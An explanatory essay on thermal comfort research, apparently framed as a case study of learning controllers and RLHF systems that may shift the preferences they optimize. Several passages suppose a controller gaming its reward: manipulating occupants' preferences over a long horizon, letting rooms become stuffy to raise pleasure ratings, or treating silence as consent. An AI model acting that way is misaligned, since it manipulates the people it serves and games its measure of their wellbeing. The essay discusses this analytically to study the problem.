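# When a system changes the preferences it is optimizing for: what thermal comfort research shows

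## A controller that learns from the people it affects

Thermal comfort is the state of mind in which a person is satisfied with the warmth or coolness of their surroundings. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for about 38% of the energy that buildings consume worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025). In a conventional building, someone chooses a setpoint, the temperature that the heating or cooling system maintains. A newer type of controller uses the reactions of the people in the room to work out when to heat or cool. It is one of a wider class of systems that learn from people's reactions and then act in ways that can change those reactions. Room temperature is a convenient case of this problem because researchers have measured for decades how people's judgement of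 a temperature depends on what they are used to, what they expect and how much control they think they have.

One such controller might heat an office with twenty staff. Every 15 minutes it reads its sensors, turns the heating on or off, and then records how people react. Twice a day a short questionnaire asks the staff whether they would like the room cooler, warmer or as it is, and each answer is a comfort vote. Anyone can also overrule the controller using a thermostat on the wall. Most of the time nobody touches the thermostat, and the controller records that too. All of this is user feedback, meaning any reaction a system learns from, including no reaction. The controller uses the feedback to revise its estimate of which temperatures bring complaints, and uses that estimate to decide what to do next. The staff then react to a temperature that their earlier reactions helped to set.

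Researchers have built or simulated each part of this loop. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to ask occupants about the conditions where their answers would be most informative, update a model of their preferences and pass its predictions to the building's controls. Liang and colleagues' controller learns only from overrides. In a house or an office, the full loop has more steps than either design covers. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, traces a cycle that runs from sensing and modelling through the building's response to what residents physically feel, negotiate with one another and finally correct. A controller has data from its sensors and from residents' corrections, but very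 little on the steps in between.

Suppose the office controller has to keep both complaints and energy use low. In its first October it holds the room at 22 °C. Over the winter it tries slightly lower temperatures and keeps those that cause no trouble. By the following October it holds the room at 20.5 °C, with hardly an override in a month. The staff may have been content at 20.5 °C all along, and the controller found this out. Or they may have preferred 22 °C at the start, and a year of slowly falling temperatures changed what they like. In the second case their preference is endogenous, meaning that it depends on the system that is supposed to satisfy it. The log of votes and overrides could be the same in both cases.

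If the staff always liked 20.5 °C, a new team with similar tastes should be comfortable from the first day. If the year in the room changed them, a new team will probably complain much as the old one would have a year earlier, and the energy saving depends on a process that nobody chose or noticed. A third possibility is that people have stopped reporting discomfort. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that a single override can reflect discomfort, a faulty prediction, a compromise within a household, care for a vulnerable resident or worry about the bill. The absence of an override is no easier to interpret.

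### The engineering picture of comfort

Standard comfort engineering cannot easily accommodate the second explanation. Its central tool is a model that the Danish engineering professor Per Ole Fanger created in the late 1960s. A person produces heat at a rate that depends on activity and loses it through the skin and breath. The model compares the heat produced with the heat the body would lose in a given room if skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels for that activity. It predicts that the person will feel neither warm nor cool if the two match, warm if the body produces more heat than it would lose, and cool if it produces less. The larger the difference, the stronger the predicted feeling.

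The calculation needs six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, mean radiant temperature (roughly, how warm the surrounding surfaces are), humidity and air speed. The other two describe the person, namely the insulation of their clothing and their level of activity. The output is the predicted mean vote, or PMV, which is the average answer that a large group of people would give on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts this vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied, or PPD:

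PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

The formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied at a predicted vote of 0, about 10% at +0.5 or −0.5, and about 26% at +1 or −1, so even in theory no temperature satisfies everybody.

The model is easy for designers to use. An engineer can estimate clothing and activity for a typical office, find the air temperature at which the predicted vote is zero, and write it into the specification before anyone moves in. In *Creating the Evidence for Adaptive Comfort*, an essay on his own career, the comfort researcher de Dear attributes the model's long popularity more to this ease of use than to the rigour of the evidence behind it. As van Hoof recounts in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort* (2008), Fanger based the model on college-aged students and meant it for steady conditions in air-conditioned buildings in moderate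 climates, whereas practising engineers need something that works for all kinds of people in any building. The model is still the basis of the international standard. The current edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), specifies how to calculate both numbers, and its foreword lists the deletion of text on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity among the main changes. This doesn't necessarily mean that the standard's drafters reject adaptation, since ISO also refers readers to a companion report for national and geographical differences, but an engineer who uses only the main document will find less about adaptation in it than before.

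The model treats the occupant as a passive recipient of the room's conditions, and none of its six inputs covers what a person is used to. Two people in the same clothes, doing the same work in the same room conditions, get the same predicted vote, whether they grew up in Singapore or Montreal and whether they have spent the past year at 20 °C or at 25 °C. Under this model, a drop in office complaints at 20.5 °C must come from thicker clothing, more active work or a change in the room's air or surfaces.

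### The adaptive view

The main alternative is adaptive comfort, the view that the temperature people find comfortable changes with the conditions they live in. Michael Humphreys and Fergus Nicol, researchers at the UK's Building Research Establishment, developed it in the 1970s from surveys in ordinary buildings. Their "adaptive principle", as de Dear reports it, is that people who are uncomfortable adjust themselves or their building in ways that restore their comfort. In the 1990s ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, commissioned Richard de Dear and Gail Brager to examine the idea using a large body of field data. Most later authors use their account of how adaptation works. In *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*, de Dear and Brager (1998) distinguish three routes of adaptation.

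Behavioural adaptation includes everything a person does, deliberately or not, that changes how much heat the body gains or loses. These actions can be personal, such as taking off a jacket; technological, such as switching on an air conditioner; or cultural, such as resting through the hottest hours of the day.

In physiological adaptation, the body's responses change after exposure to heat or cold, so that the same conditions strain it less. Acclimatization happens within a person's lifetime, while genetic adaptation takes generations and is therefore irrelevant to an office controller.

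On the psychological route, past experience and expectation change how a person perceives and judges the sensation, while the physical situation and the body's responses may stay the same. De Dear and Brager compare this to habituation, in which repeated exposure to a stimulus weakens the response. De Dear later connected it with the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge every stimulus against a baseline set by their earlier experience. De Dear's example is that Londoners would declare a heatwave at a daily maximum that nobody in Sydney would remark on.

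The staff in the example office can adapt by all three routes at once. As the controller lowers the temperature, they start keeping cardigans on their chairs. Their bodies may adjust a little. After some months, they also come to expect an office to be cool. Fanger's model accounts for the cardigans if somebody updates the clothing input, which is why de Dear and Brager call the heat-balance model partially adaptive and present their own approach as a complement to it. None of the model's six inputs captures the changed expectation.

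Their most consequential claim is that people in the adaptive model "play an active role in creating their own thermal preferences" rather than passively receiving a thermal environment. A companion review, Brager and De Dear's *Thermal adaptation in the built environment* (1998), describes the person as an agent who interacts with the surroundings through "multiple feedback loops". Surveys from many climates provide evidence on how far this is true and by what mechanism. If it is true to any considerable degree, then as the office controller adjusts to the staff, the staff also adjust to the temperatures it produces.

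### Reward, policy and horizon

How a controller behaves in that situation depends on what its designers built it to maximize. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state (everything it has data on at that moment), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The program's optimization target is the expected total reward over time, and training searches for the policy that maximizes it.

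In the controller of Liang and colleagues, the state includes indoor and outdoor temperature, the time of day, whether anyone is present, the price of electricity and a record of all overrides in the past four hours. The two actions are HVAC on and HVAC off. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of the electricity cost and a discomfort penalty, and the designers choose the weights. They compute the discomfort penalty from overrides alone, without using temperature. Each new override adds a larger penalty the more overrides there were in the preceding four hours and the more recent they were. Under the published formula, an isolated override adds no penalty in itself, one that comes 15 minutes after another adds about 1.65 units, and one that comes two hours after another adds about 1.07. When people are present and nobody intervenes, the controller earns a small bonus, because the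 absence of feedback suggests that no immediate change is necessary.

So the target is few overrides and low bills. Overrides are the only measure of comfort, on the assumption that uncomfortable people will override the controller.

Horizon is the number of future steps that count when a system chooses an action. With a horizon of one step, only the immediate reward counts, so a controller would never warm an empty office at seven in the morning, because heating costs money and nobody is there to complain. With a horizon of several hours, warming the office is worthwhile because it prevents a run of overrides at nine. Many systems have no sharp cut-off and instead use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With 15-minute steps and an illustrative factor of 0.99, a reward one day ahead counts for about 38% as much as an immediate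 one, and a reward one month ahead counts for practically nothing.

*From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. One of its controllers, a contextual bandit, optimizes a single step at a time, while two others, based on Q-learning, also count future rewards. How far ahead a controller plans matters in the office because people's preferences take weeks or months to change. A controller with a short horizon can cause such a change without taking the eventual benefit into account, but with a long enough horizon the benefit is counted, and changing the person can become part of the best available policy.

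### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

In a heating system, the designers can write a reward by hand. For many other tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a question, nobody knows how to write one, so developers let the system learn it from people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure as having two phases. Developers first collect human judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a given behaviour. They then train the system to score highly on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the language models behind chatbots, the judgements are typically comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and marks the better one.

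The heating system of Ihianle and colleagues has the same two-phase structure. They first trained a "comfort oracle" for each participant in an existing data set, using skin temperature, heart rate, weather and the participant's own votes. The oracle estimates the probability that this person would prefer to be cooler, warmer or left as they are. The researchers then trained the controllers to keep the oracle's comfort predictions high. The oracle's estimates vary with the readings, but the way it turns readings into preferences stays the same throughout the controllers' training.

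Research in this field normally treats preferences as fixed. Liang and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated occupant whose comfort temperature stays at 22 °C whatever the controller does. If the controller leaves the heating off when it should be on, the probability that the occupant overrides it in any 15-minute step is found by dividing the deviation from 22 °C by 3 and squaring the result, up to a maximum. At 20.5 °C the probability is (1.5 ÷ 3)², or 25%. An hour at that temperature with the heating off would therefore pass without an override about one time in three, so the absence of overrides is weak evidence of comfort over short periods. Over a month, there would be enough overrides to make the discomfort clear, because this occupant can never come to like 20.5 °C. In AI more broadly, Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques (methods for making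 AI systems act according to human preferences) represent a person's preferences with a single static reward function, although real people's preferences change and the system itself may be among the causes.

Treating preferences as fixed makes the mathematics tractable, and for a test that lasts a few days it is probably close to the truth. Learning controllers can also cope with some change. If staff start to prefer a warmer room because several of them now cycle to work and arrive in thin clothes, the next update will adjust to their new votes and overrides. But if the controller caused the change, the update fits it more closely to preferences it produced itself, and in the data this looks like ordinary improvement. Regular retraining does not remove the problem. As Carroll and colleagues note, a person whose preferences a system has already shifted may ask, at the next round of data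 collection, for things to stay as they are.

A longer log would therefore help only a little in the office, because every additional vote comes from someone who has already spent the year at the temperatures the controller chose.

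## What a comfort vote measures

The questionnaire in the example office asks staff whether they would like the room cooler, warmer or as it is. Researchers also ask other questions about temperature, and one person's answers can point a controller in different directions. Four kinds of report are common:

- Sensation: how warm or cold the person feels, usually on the seven-point scale from cold to hot that Fanger's model predicts.
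- Acceptability: whether the conditions are acceptable or unacceptable.
- Preference: whether the person wants to be warmer, cooler or neither.
- Comfort or pleasure: how pleasant the person finds the conditions, for example from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable".

A sensation vote is a description, while the other three are judgements. Schweiker, Fuchs and colleagues (2016), in *Challenging the assumptions for thermal sensation scales*, separate the question "how do you feel" from "how do you find it", and describe how often researchers have merged them. In 1923 Houghten and Yagloglou asked people whether they were comfortable, whether they wanted a change and in which direction, then converted the answers into a single scale from "too cold" to "too warm". Gagge's group used separate scales for sensation and comfort in 1967, but reported the relation between them for only three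 people. Fanger drew on that work when he counted everyone who votes cool, cold, warm or hot as dissatisfied. The percentage dissatisfied in his model is therefore a prediction of sensation votes, from which he inferred dissatisfaction.

### Neutral and preferred temperatures

Someone who votes "slightly cool" may want no change. *Do people like to feel "neutral"?*, an analysis of two large databases of field studies, found that many people who wanted no change did not feel neutral. In a study with the same main title, Humphreys and Hancock (2007) asked people at university lectures and at home how they felt and how they would have liked to feel. In 57% of 868 comparisons, the sensation they wanted was not neutral. The conference version of that study gives 48% for the same number of comparisons, so "about half" is a safer summary than either figure. The conference version also found that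 some people consistently wanted to feel warmer than others did.

De Dear and Brager measured the difference in degrees. To find a building's neutral temperature, they grouped its sensation votes by half-degree steps of indoor temperature, fitted a straight line to the group averages and took the temperature at which the line crossed zero. For the preferred temperature they used the question about wanting to be warmer or cooler, which gave them usable answers in 55 of their 160 buildings. They took the temperature at which as many people wanted to be warmer as wanted to be cooler. In buildings with central heating and air conditioning, the gap depended on the climate:

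preferred temperature − neutral temperature = 0.95 − 0.07 × outdoor temperature

When the daily average outdoor temperature, adjusted for humidity, was 0 °C, people preferred a room about 1 °C warmer than their neutral temperature. When it was 28 °C, they preferred one about 1 °C cooler. The average sensation vote in these buildings rose by about half a scale point per °C of indoor temperature, so in a cold climate an office at the temperature its occupants preferred would have an average vote of roughly +0.5. In naturally ventilated buildings, De Dear and Brager found no significant relationship between outdoor temperature and the gap between preferred and neutral temperatures.

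The gap affects estimates of how far people adapt. Neutral temperatures in the centrally conditioned buildings rose with the outdoor temperature, but after de Dear and Brager corrected for the gap, the temperature people preferred varied by less than 2 °C across climates whose outdoor temperatures spanned about 40 °C. So some of the apparent adaptation in these buildings was a difference in the word people used for the condition they liked.

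People also interpret the scale differently. Schweiker and colleagues gave 33 people in their twenties a 10 cm line and asked them to mark where each of the seven labels belonged. Most spaced the labels unevenly, but averaging sensation votes assumes even spacing. The participants also differed widely over which part of the line they would call comfortable. Schweiker and colleagues cite work by Wong and Khoo in which the share of people counted as comfortable under comparable conditions ranged from 21% to 70%, depending on the scale used.

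### How well the heat-balance model predicts votes

Fanger's model predicts sensation, so researchers can check it against people's actual votes. The largest collection of such votes is the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II. Földváry Ličina, Cheung and colleagues assembled it from field studies in ordinary buildings (*Development of the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II*, 2018). They accepted only studies that had measured conditions in the room at the place and time of each vote.

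*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared 56,771 of these votes with the model's predictions. The model predicted the right point on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and on average it was wrong by one point. It was most accurate when it predicted "neutral", at 43%. When it predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the seven answers at random. "Neutral" was also the most common vote, at 23,035, so always predicting "neutral" would have been right about 41% of the time, more often than the model.

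Fanger meant the model to predict the average vote of a group, not every individual's vote, but Cheung and colleagues found that it was inaccurate for averages too. When the predicted vote rose by one point, the average actual vote rose by only 0.41. In rooms where the model predicted "cold", occupants felt, on average, about "slightly cool". Some of the error probably comes from the inputs, since field researchers usually estimate activity from a table and clothing from a checklist, but a designer or a controller will rarely have better inputs. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, a separate test on 41,977 records from China, found similar accuracy: 41.2% in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

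Acceptability votes fit the predictions even less well. The share of "acceptable" votes was 75% in rooms where the model predicted a neutral sensation and close to 75% in rooms where it predicted "cool" or "cold".

Cheung and colleagues found that the formula for converting a sensation vote into a percentage dissatisfied was more accurate with people's actual votes than with predicted ones. About 5% of those who voted "neutral" called the conditions unacceptable, much as Fanger expected. Further from neutral, the formula overestimated dissatisfaction. It predicts that 77% of people who vote "cool" will be dissatisfied, but the observed figure was about 41%, so about six in ten people who felt cool still found the room acceptable.

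### Tighter temperature control

Standards nevertheless use the predicted vote to grade buildings. The 2005 edition of the international standard has three classes. Class A requires a predicted vote within 0.2 of neutral, which for a typical office in summer means 24.5 ± 1 °C. Class B allows a vote within 0.5 of neutral (± 1.5 °C), and class C within 0.7 (± 2.5 °C). A narrower range takes more energy to maintain, and class A is justified on the grounds that it should leave fewer people dissatisfied.

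*Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (Arens, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010) tested this with three databases of occupant satisfaction. Class A did not improve satisfaction, and classes B and C differed little. *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings* (Li, Parkinson and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on Database II using all four kinds of report.

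| Report | Answers that count as satisfied | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | "acceptable" | 77.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Sensation | slightly cool, neutral or slightly warm | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Preference | "no change" | 53.3% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| Comfort | 3.5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 6 | 81.4% | 80.8% | 80.6% |

The three classes give almost the same result on every scale. Each looser class in the table includes the votes from the stricter ones, which makes the classes look more alike than they are. But the published figures imply that about 76% of the votes from rooms that met class C but missed class A were "acceptable", so the difference from class A is still under two percentage points. Fanger's formula predicts that satisfaction falls by about nine points between the edge of class A and the edge of class C.

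The results vary far more between scales than between classes. In class A rooms, nearly 78% of the acceptability votes were favourable, but only 53% of the preference votes were for no change. Not every study asked every question, so these percentages come from partly different groups of people. If the groups are comparable, at least a quarter of the occupants found the room acceptable but still wanted it warmer or cooler.

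Even on the most favourable scale, almost a fifth of the class A votes were on the uncomfortable side, compared with the about 5% that Fanger's formula predicts near neutral. Brager, Zhang and Arens (2015) report in *Evolving opportunities for providing thermal comfort* that 41% of the office workers who answered their research centre's broader workplace survey were dissatisfied with the thermal environment.

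People may notice temperature differences that these analyses miss. Both compare votes from rooms that happened to fall into each class, and neither follows the same people before and after someone tightened the control. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary sensors are too imprecise to separate the classes reliably. If many rooms end up in the wrong class, the classes will look alike even if occupants can feel the difference. The evidence still counts heavily against paying for a narrow band around the model's predicted neutral temperature, because that prediction is often wrong and people in the same room disagree about what is neutral.

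The choice of report also determines how wide a temperature range a controller could use. Li and colleagues first looked for temperatures that at least 80% of people voted "acceptable", which for offices gave only 23 to 24 °C. They then estimated each person's neutral temperature and took the range containing the middle 80% of these estimates. These ranges were 7.4 to 12.2 °C wide, depending on the building type and season. They favour the second method because its results changed much less when they split the data at random. But this range gets wider the more people disagree, and any one person might not accept all of it.

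### Pleasure and the state of the body

Holding a room at neutral also rules out most thermal pleasure. The same stimulus can please or displease depending on the state of the body, an effect called alliesthesia. A cool breeze is pleasant for someone who is overheated and unpleasant for someone who is already chilled. Brager and colleagues explain that strong pleasure of this kind needs a body that is slightly too warm or too cool and a stimulus that brings it back towards neutral, as when someone walks into a cool cinema on a hot day. The pleasure is short-lived, and people who start out neutral don't get the same pleasure from the same air.

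Pleasure can last longer when it comes from a contrast between one part of the body and the rest. In laboratory tests at Brager's research centre, people responded most positively to warm feet when the rest of the body was cool, and to cool feet when the rest was warm. The effect was asymmetrical, because overly cold feet made people uncomfortable even when their bodies were warm overall.

A high rating for pleasure is therefore evidence of a change or a contrast. If staff came in from the heat and rated a 22 °C office as delightful, a controller that then held 22 °C all day would not reproduce what they enjoyed, which was the change from the heat outside.

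### Overrides and silence

All of these reports depend on asking people, and people tire of questionnaires. Many controllers learn from behaviour instead. *Data-Driven Estimation of Occupant Thermal Preferences from Air Conditioner Control Behavior* (2026) describes a test in four homes. A neural network inferred each household's preferred temperature range from its past use of the air conditioner, and the controller then cooled only to the warm end of that range. This used less energy than manual control, and occupants were about as satisfied. The result is encouraging, but four homes is a small sample, and people at home can usually reach the controls.

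A thermostat change shows that someone was able to act, was bothered enough to do so, and wanted the room warmer or cooler. It is weaker evidence of the temperature they would like. In *Control for the People*, Baker and Hoyt report data from 16 sites that used Comfy, an office system made by the company they worked for. Users click to ask for warmer or cooler air, or to report that they are comfortable. On average, they asked for cooling at 23.3 °C and for warming at 21.8 °C, only 1.5 °C lower. Almost one user in ten asked for warming at an average temperature above the 23.3 °C at which users typically asked for cooling. Baker and Hoyt suggest that clothing, humidity or a badly placed sensor could explain some of this. In meeting rooms, where requests for cooling were much more common than requests for warming, they suspect that people sometimes just wanted fresh air.

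Silence is harder to interpret, because people who are uncomfortable can do many things besides adjust the thermostat. *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter in ASHRAE's engineering handbook, lists changing clothes, activity, posture or place, opening a window, complaining and leaving. A controller that logs only thermostat changes records none of these. De Dear and Brager found that people in naturally ventilated buildings wore less as the rooms got warmer, by about 0.1 clo for every 2 °C. (One clo is roughly the insulation of indoor winter clothing.) Brager and colleagues describe a winter trial in an 18-person office wing where each person had a small foot heater. The researchers lowered the setpoint from 21 °C to 19 °C and later raised it again, and the acceptability votes did not change. A controller with no data on the heaters could treat 19 °C as acceptable to these people and wrongly apply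 that to later tenants who don't have heaters.

People may also stay silent because they have given up or have no access to the controls. In the centrally controlled buildings in de Dear and Brager's database, individuals had little or no control over their surroundings. Waiting longer for requests does not solve this. Suppose 20 out of 100 staff are uncomfortable. Ten of them each have a one-in-ten chance of making a request on any given day, and the other ten never make one. Comfortable people make no requests. After one day, about 99 people are still silent, and 19 of those are uncomfortable. After 20 working days, about 91 are silent, and 11 of those, or 12%, are uncomfortable. The uncomfortable share of silent people can never fall below 10 in 90, or 11%, because the controller cannot distinguish people who never act from people who are comfortable.

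The Comfy data leave the same doubt. Use of the system fell somewhat after the first few months, and Baker and Hoyt call the later level healthy because people should have less to ask for as the system learns. They may well be right, but use would also fall if some people had stopped expecting their clicks to help, and a count of clicks cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What each signal would train a controller to do

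If the office controller learned from sensation votes, it would move the setpoint until the average vote was zero. De Dear and Brager's equation implies that, in a cold winter, the controller would settle about 1 °C below the temperature the staff would choose.

If a controller used acceptability votes, the result would depend mostly on energy costs. Acceptability changes little over a wide range of conditions, while in simulations that Brager and colleagues cite, a building saves roughly 10% of its heating and cooling energy for each degree it widens its temperature range. A controller that weighed the two would probably drift to the cheapest temperature at which votes had not yet clearly worsened, and could stay there indefinitely with a fifth of the staff dissatisfied.

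Preference votes are a better guide, and Li and colleagues recommend them for controlling buildings. The controller would set the temperature so that requests for more heat and less heat were equally common. Both kinds of request would keep coming, because a single setpoint cannot suit people who disagree. Pleasure ratings would be a poor target because pleasure is greatest when relief follows discomfort. A controller that maximized pleasure could raise the ratings by letting the room become stuffy before sending in cool air.

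A controller trained to minimize overrides would score equally well whether the staff were comfortable, had put on cardigans or had given up on the controls. If it also treated silence as acceptance, it would reduce heating or cooling to save energy until somebody objected. Baker and Hoyt note that if nobody used Comfy, it would gradually heat and cool every occupied zone less, which could leave people uncomfortable. Such a system serves the people who click, and only about 20% of Comfy's users did so every week. Asking a few of the silent people what they would prefer, and recording who can reach the controls, would take little effort and remove some of the ambiguity.

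Ratings and clicks on a website raise the same difficulties. A click, like a thermostat change, shows that someone chose one of the options available at that moment. A star rating can mix tolerance with enjoyment. A user who stops complaining may be satisfied, or may have concluded that complaining does not work.

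## How living with a temperature changes what people want

The staff of the example office may have stopped complaining because they came to like 20.5 °C by living with it. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly by surveying people in many buildings, sometimes by questioning people who have moved, and only occasionally by testing the same people repeatedly.

### Surveys across many buildings

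De Dear and Brager had about 21,000 sets of observations from their 160 buildings, in places as different as Bangkok, Athens and Montreal. Each set linked one person's votes to the room conditions at that moment, the person's clothing and the weather outside. Occupants of the naturally ventilated buildings could at least open a window, unlike those in the centrally conditioned ones.

In both naturally ventilated and centrally conditioned buildings, the neutral temperature was higher where the weather was warmer. It rose more than twice as steeply in naturally ventilated buildings, ranging from about 20 °C to 27 °C. In centrally conditioned buildings it generally stayed between 21 °C and 25 °C. The average vote of people in naturally ventilated buildings also changed less with indoor temperature, moving by 0.27 scale points per °C, about half the rate in centrally conditioned buildings. De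 Dear and Brager used each building's slope to estimate the range of temperatures that 80% of occupants would accept. On average, this range was 6.9 °C wide with natural ventilation and 4.1 °C wide with central conditioning. Both widths depend on Fanger's assumption about how many people are dissatisfied at a given average vote, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either number.

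Some of this involves no change in what people want, only lighter clothing and more air movement in hot buildings. To see how much, de Dear and Brager gave Fanger's model each building's average clothing, activity, air speed and humidity, and calculated the temperature at which it predicted a neutral vote. In centrally conditioned buildings the predictions followed the observed comfort temperatures almost exactly, with an offset of 0.1 °C, after a correction for the gap between neutral and preferred temperatures. Clothing and air speed explained all of the small variation between climates, which left nothing for expectation to explain. (This is compatible with the large errors that Cheung and colleagues later found in the model. A model can place the comfort temperature correctly and still exaggerate how cold people feel below it.)

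In naturally ventilated buildings, the observed comfort temperature rose with the outdoor temperature almost twice as steeply as the model predicted, so clothing and air speed accounted for only about half of the effect. De Dear and Brager attributed the other half to expectation by elimination. The only other remaining candidate was physiological acclimatization, and laboratory experiments had found little sign of it at ordinary indoor temperatures. Nobody had measured the occupants' expectations, so other differences between the buildings could also account for some of the unexplained half.

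Two decades later, *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model* (Parkinson, de Dear and Brager, 2020) repeated the analysis on 60,321 office records from the larger ASHRAE database. About a quarter of the records came from the original database, so the test was only partly independent. The new database did not identify individual buildings, so the researchers inferred 135 buildings from the publication, city, season and type of conditioning.

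In naturally ventilated buildings, the neutral temperature rose by 0.28 °C for each 1 °C rise in outdoor temperature, close to the 0.31 in ASHRAE's adaptive standard. In mixed-mode buildings, which combine opening windows with air conditioning, the slope was 0.24. Parkinson and colleagues then replaced air temperature with standard effective temperature, which also accounts for clothing, air speed, humidity and the other inputs to the body's heat balance. The slopes fell to 0.18 and 0.16. On this analysis, physical factors such as clothing and air movement explain about a third of the effect, rather than half. The rest could come from expectation, physiology or people's opportunities to adjust their surroundings, which the database did not record. Culture may also play a part, since neutral temperatures in Asian buildings were 1 to 2 °C higher than in Western ones at comparable outdoor temperatures.

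Parkinson and colleagues compared each building's neutral temperature with its average indoor temperature during the survey. Indoor temperature accounted for 96% to 98% of the variation in neutral temperature, depending on the type of building, while outdoor temperature accounted for 31% to 53%. Neutral temperature rose with indoor temperature at the same rate in all three building types. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that people adapt mainly to the temperatures they experience indoors, including in air-conditioned buildings. If so, the weather predicts comfort in naturally ventilated buildings because indoor temperatures there follow the weather. Humphreys found the same pattern in a 1975 review of 36 field studies, whose participants were comfortable at indoor temperatures spanning more than 13 °C.

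This near-perfect correlation is partly arithmetic, however. A straight line fitted to a building's votes passes through, or very near, the building's average temperature and average vote. It follows that:

neutral temperature = average indoor temperature − (average vote ÷ slope)

If a building averages 27 °C and its occupants' average vote is +0.2, with votes rising by 0.4 points per °C, its neutral temperature is 26.5 °C. Whenever the average vote is close to neutral, the neutral temperature has to be close to the average indoor temperature. So the correlation between the two temperatures adds little to the simpler fact that groups of people in rooms at very different temperatures tend to feel roughly neutral on average. They may have adapted to their rooms or adjusted their rooms until they felt neutral.

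In some buildings, people have also clearly not adapted. Parkinson and colleagues cite an investigation by the US government's property agency, which put the best summer temperature for offices at up to 25.6 °C. Many of the agency's buildings were well below that, and 61% of their users felt too cold.

### Moving between heated and unheated homes

China's heating policy lets researchers compare groups of people who had less choice about their indoor temperature. Since the 1950s, the government has provided district heating, which supplies whole neighbourhoods from a central source, in cities north of the Huai River but not south of it. Northern homes are about 20 °C in winter, while indoor temperatures in the southern cities of Shanghai, Chongqing and Changsha are typically between 8 and 14 °C.

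In *Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) used this contrast to study people who had moved as well as people who had stayed. They ran an online survey over two winters, from December 2014 to February 2016, and analysed 4,411 responses. Respondents described their general impression of winter conditions in their current home and in their home town.

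| Group | Respondents | Share comfortable in current home |
|---|---|---|
| Always lived in the north | 988 | 71% |
| Moved from south to north | 1,138 | 72.5% to 82.6%, with no trend over time |
| Always lived in the south | 1,616 | 60.2% |
| Moved from north to south | 669 | 30.4% in the first year, 58.9% after four years or more |

Among lifelong southerners, 74% of sensation votes were on the cold side, yet 60% were comfortable. That is only 11 points below the northern figure, even though southern homes were 6 to 12 °C colder.

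Northerners who had moved south were mostly uncomfortable at first, but the longer they had been there, the closer their answers were to those of lifelong southerners. With more than 100 people in the first-year group and more than 200 in the last, the rise of 28.5 points is far too large to be due to chance. Southerners who had moved north were about as comfortable in their first year as in any later one. *The dynamics of thermal comfort expectations* (Luo, de Dear and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of the survey, reported the same asymmetry.

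A room at 20 °C may please a newcomer on the first evening, so high comfort in the first year doesn't prove that the southerners' expectations had changed. To measure expectations more directly, Luo and colleagues calculated a "demand factor". For each point on the seven-point sensation scale, from cold to hot, they took the percentage of people choosing that point who were uncomfortable. They added up a group's seven percentages and divided the total by the same sum for all respondents. A factor above 1 means the group is harder to please than average when it feels equally warm or cold. Lifelong northerners scored 1.13 and lifelong southerners 0.80.

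The size of that difference is uncertain because the formula gives each of the seven points equal weight, however few votes it received. The figures for "warm" and "hot" are each based on fewer than ten southern votes. If the formula uses only the four points from "cool" to "slightly warm", where both groups cast more than 50 votes, the factors are 1.13 and 0.95. The northerners are still harder to please, but the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.18.

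The demand factor of people who moved north rose to about the northern level within a year. Among people who moved south, it fell slowly and was still above the southern level after more than four years. Luo and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The movers' memories are consistent with this pattern. People who had left the south remembered its homes as close to "cool" on average (−1.87) and slightly uncomfortable, while those who had never left rated them nearer to "slightly cool" (−1.17) and slightly comfortable. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that memory may have exaggerated the contrast.

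People adapted to humidity in a similar way whichever direction they moved. Indoor relative humidity in winter is about 30% in the north and up to 70% or more in the south, and lifelong residents of both regions were about equally comfortable with the humidity they had. Both groups of movers preferred the humidity of the place they came from, and both became harder to please just after the move. Their demand factors then fell gradually, without quite reaching the level of lifelong residents. The asymmetry in the temperature results therefore doesn't apply to adaptation in general, and may arise because most people find 20 °C better than 10 °C to begin with, whereas neither dry nor damp air is clearly better.

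### Other explanations for the movers' answers

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence that people changed. Nobody measured the temperature in the respondents' homes, and respondents rated their previous homes from memory. Age may account for some of the difference in demand factor, since about 29% of the lifelong northerners were 40 or older, compared with 8% of the lifelong southerners.

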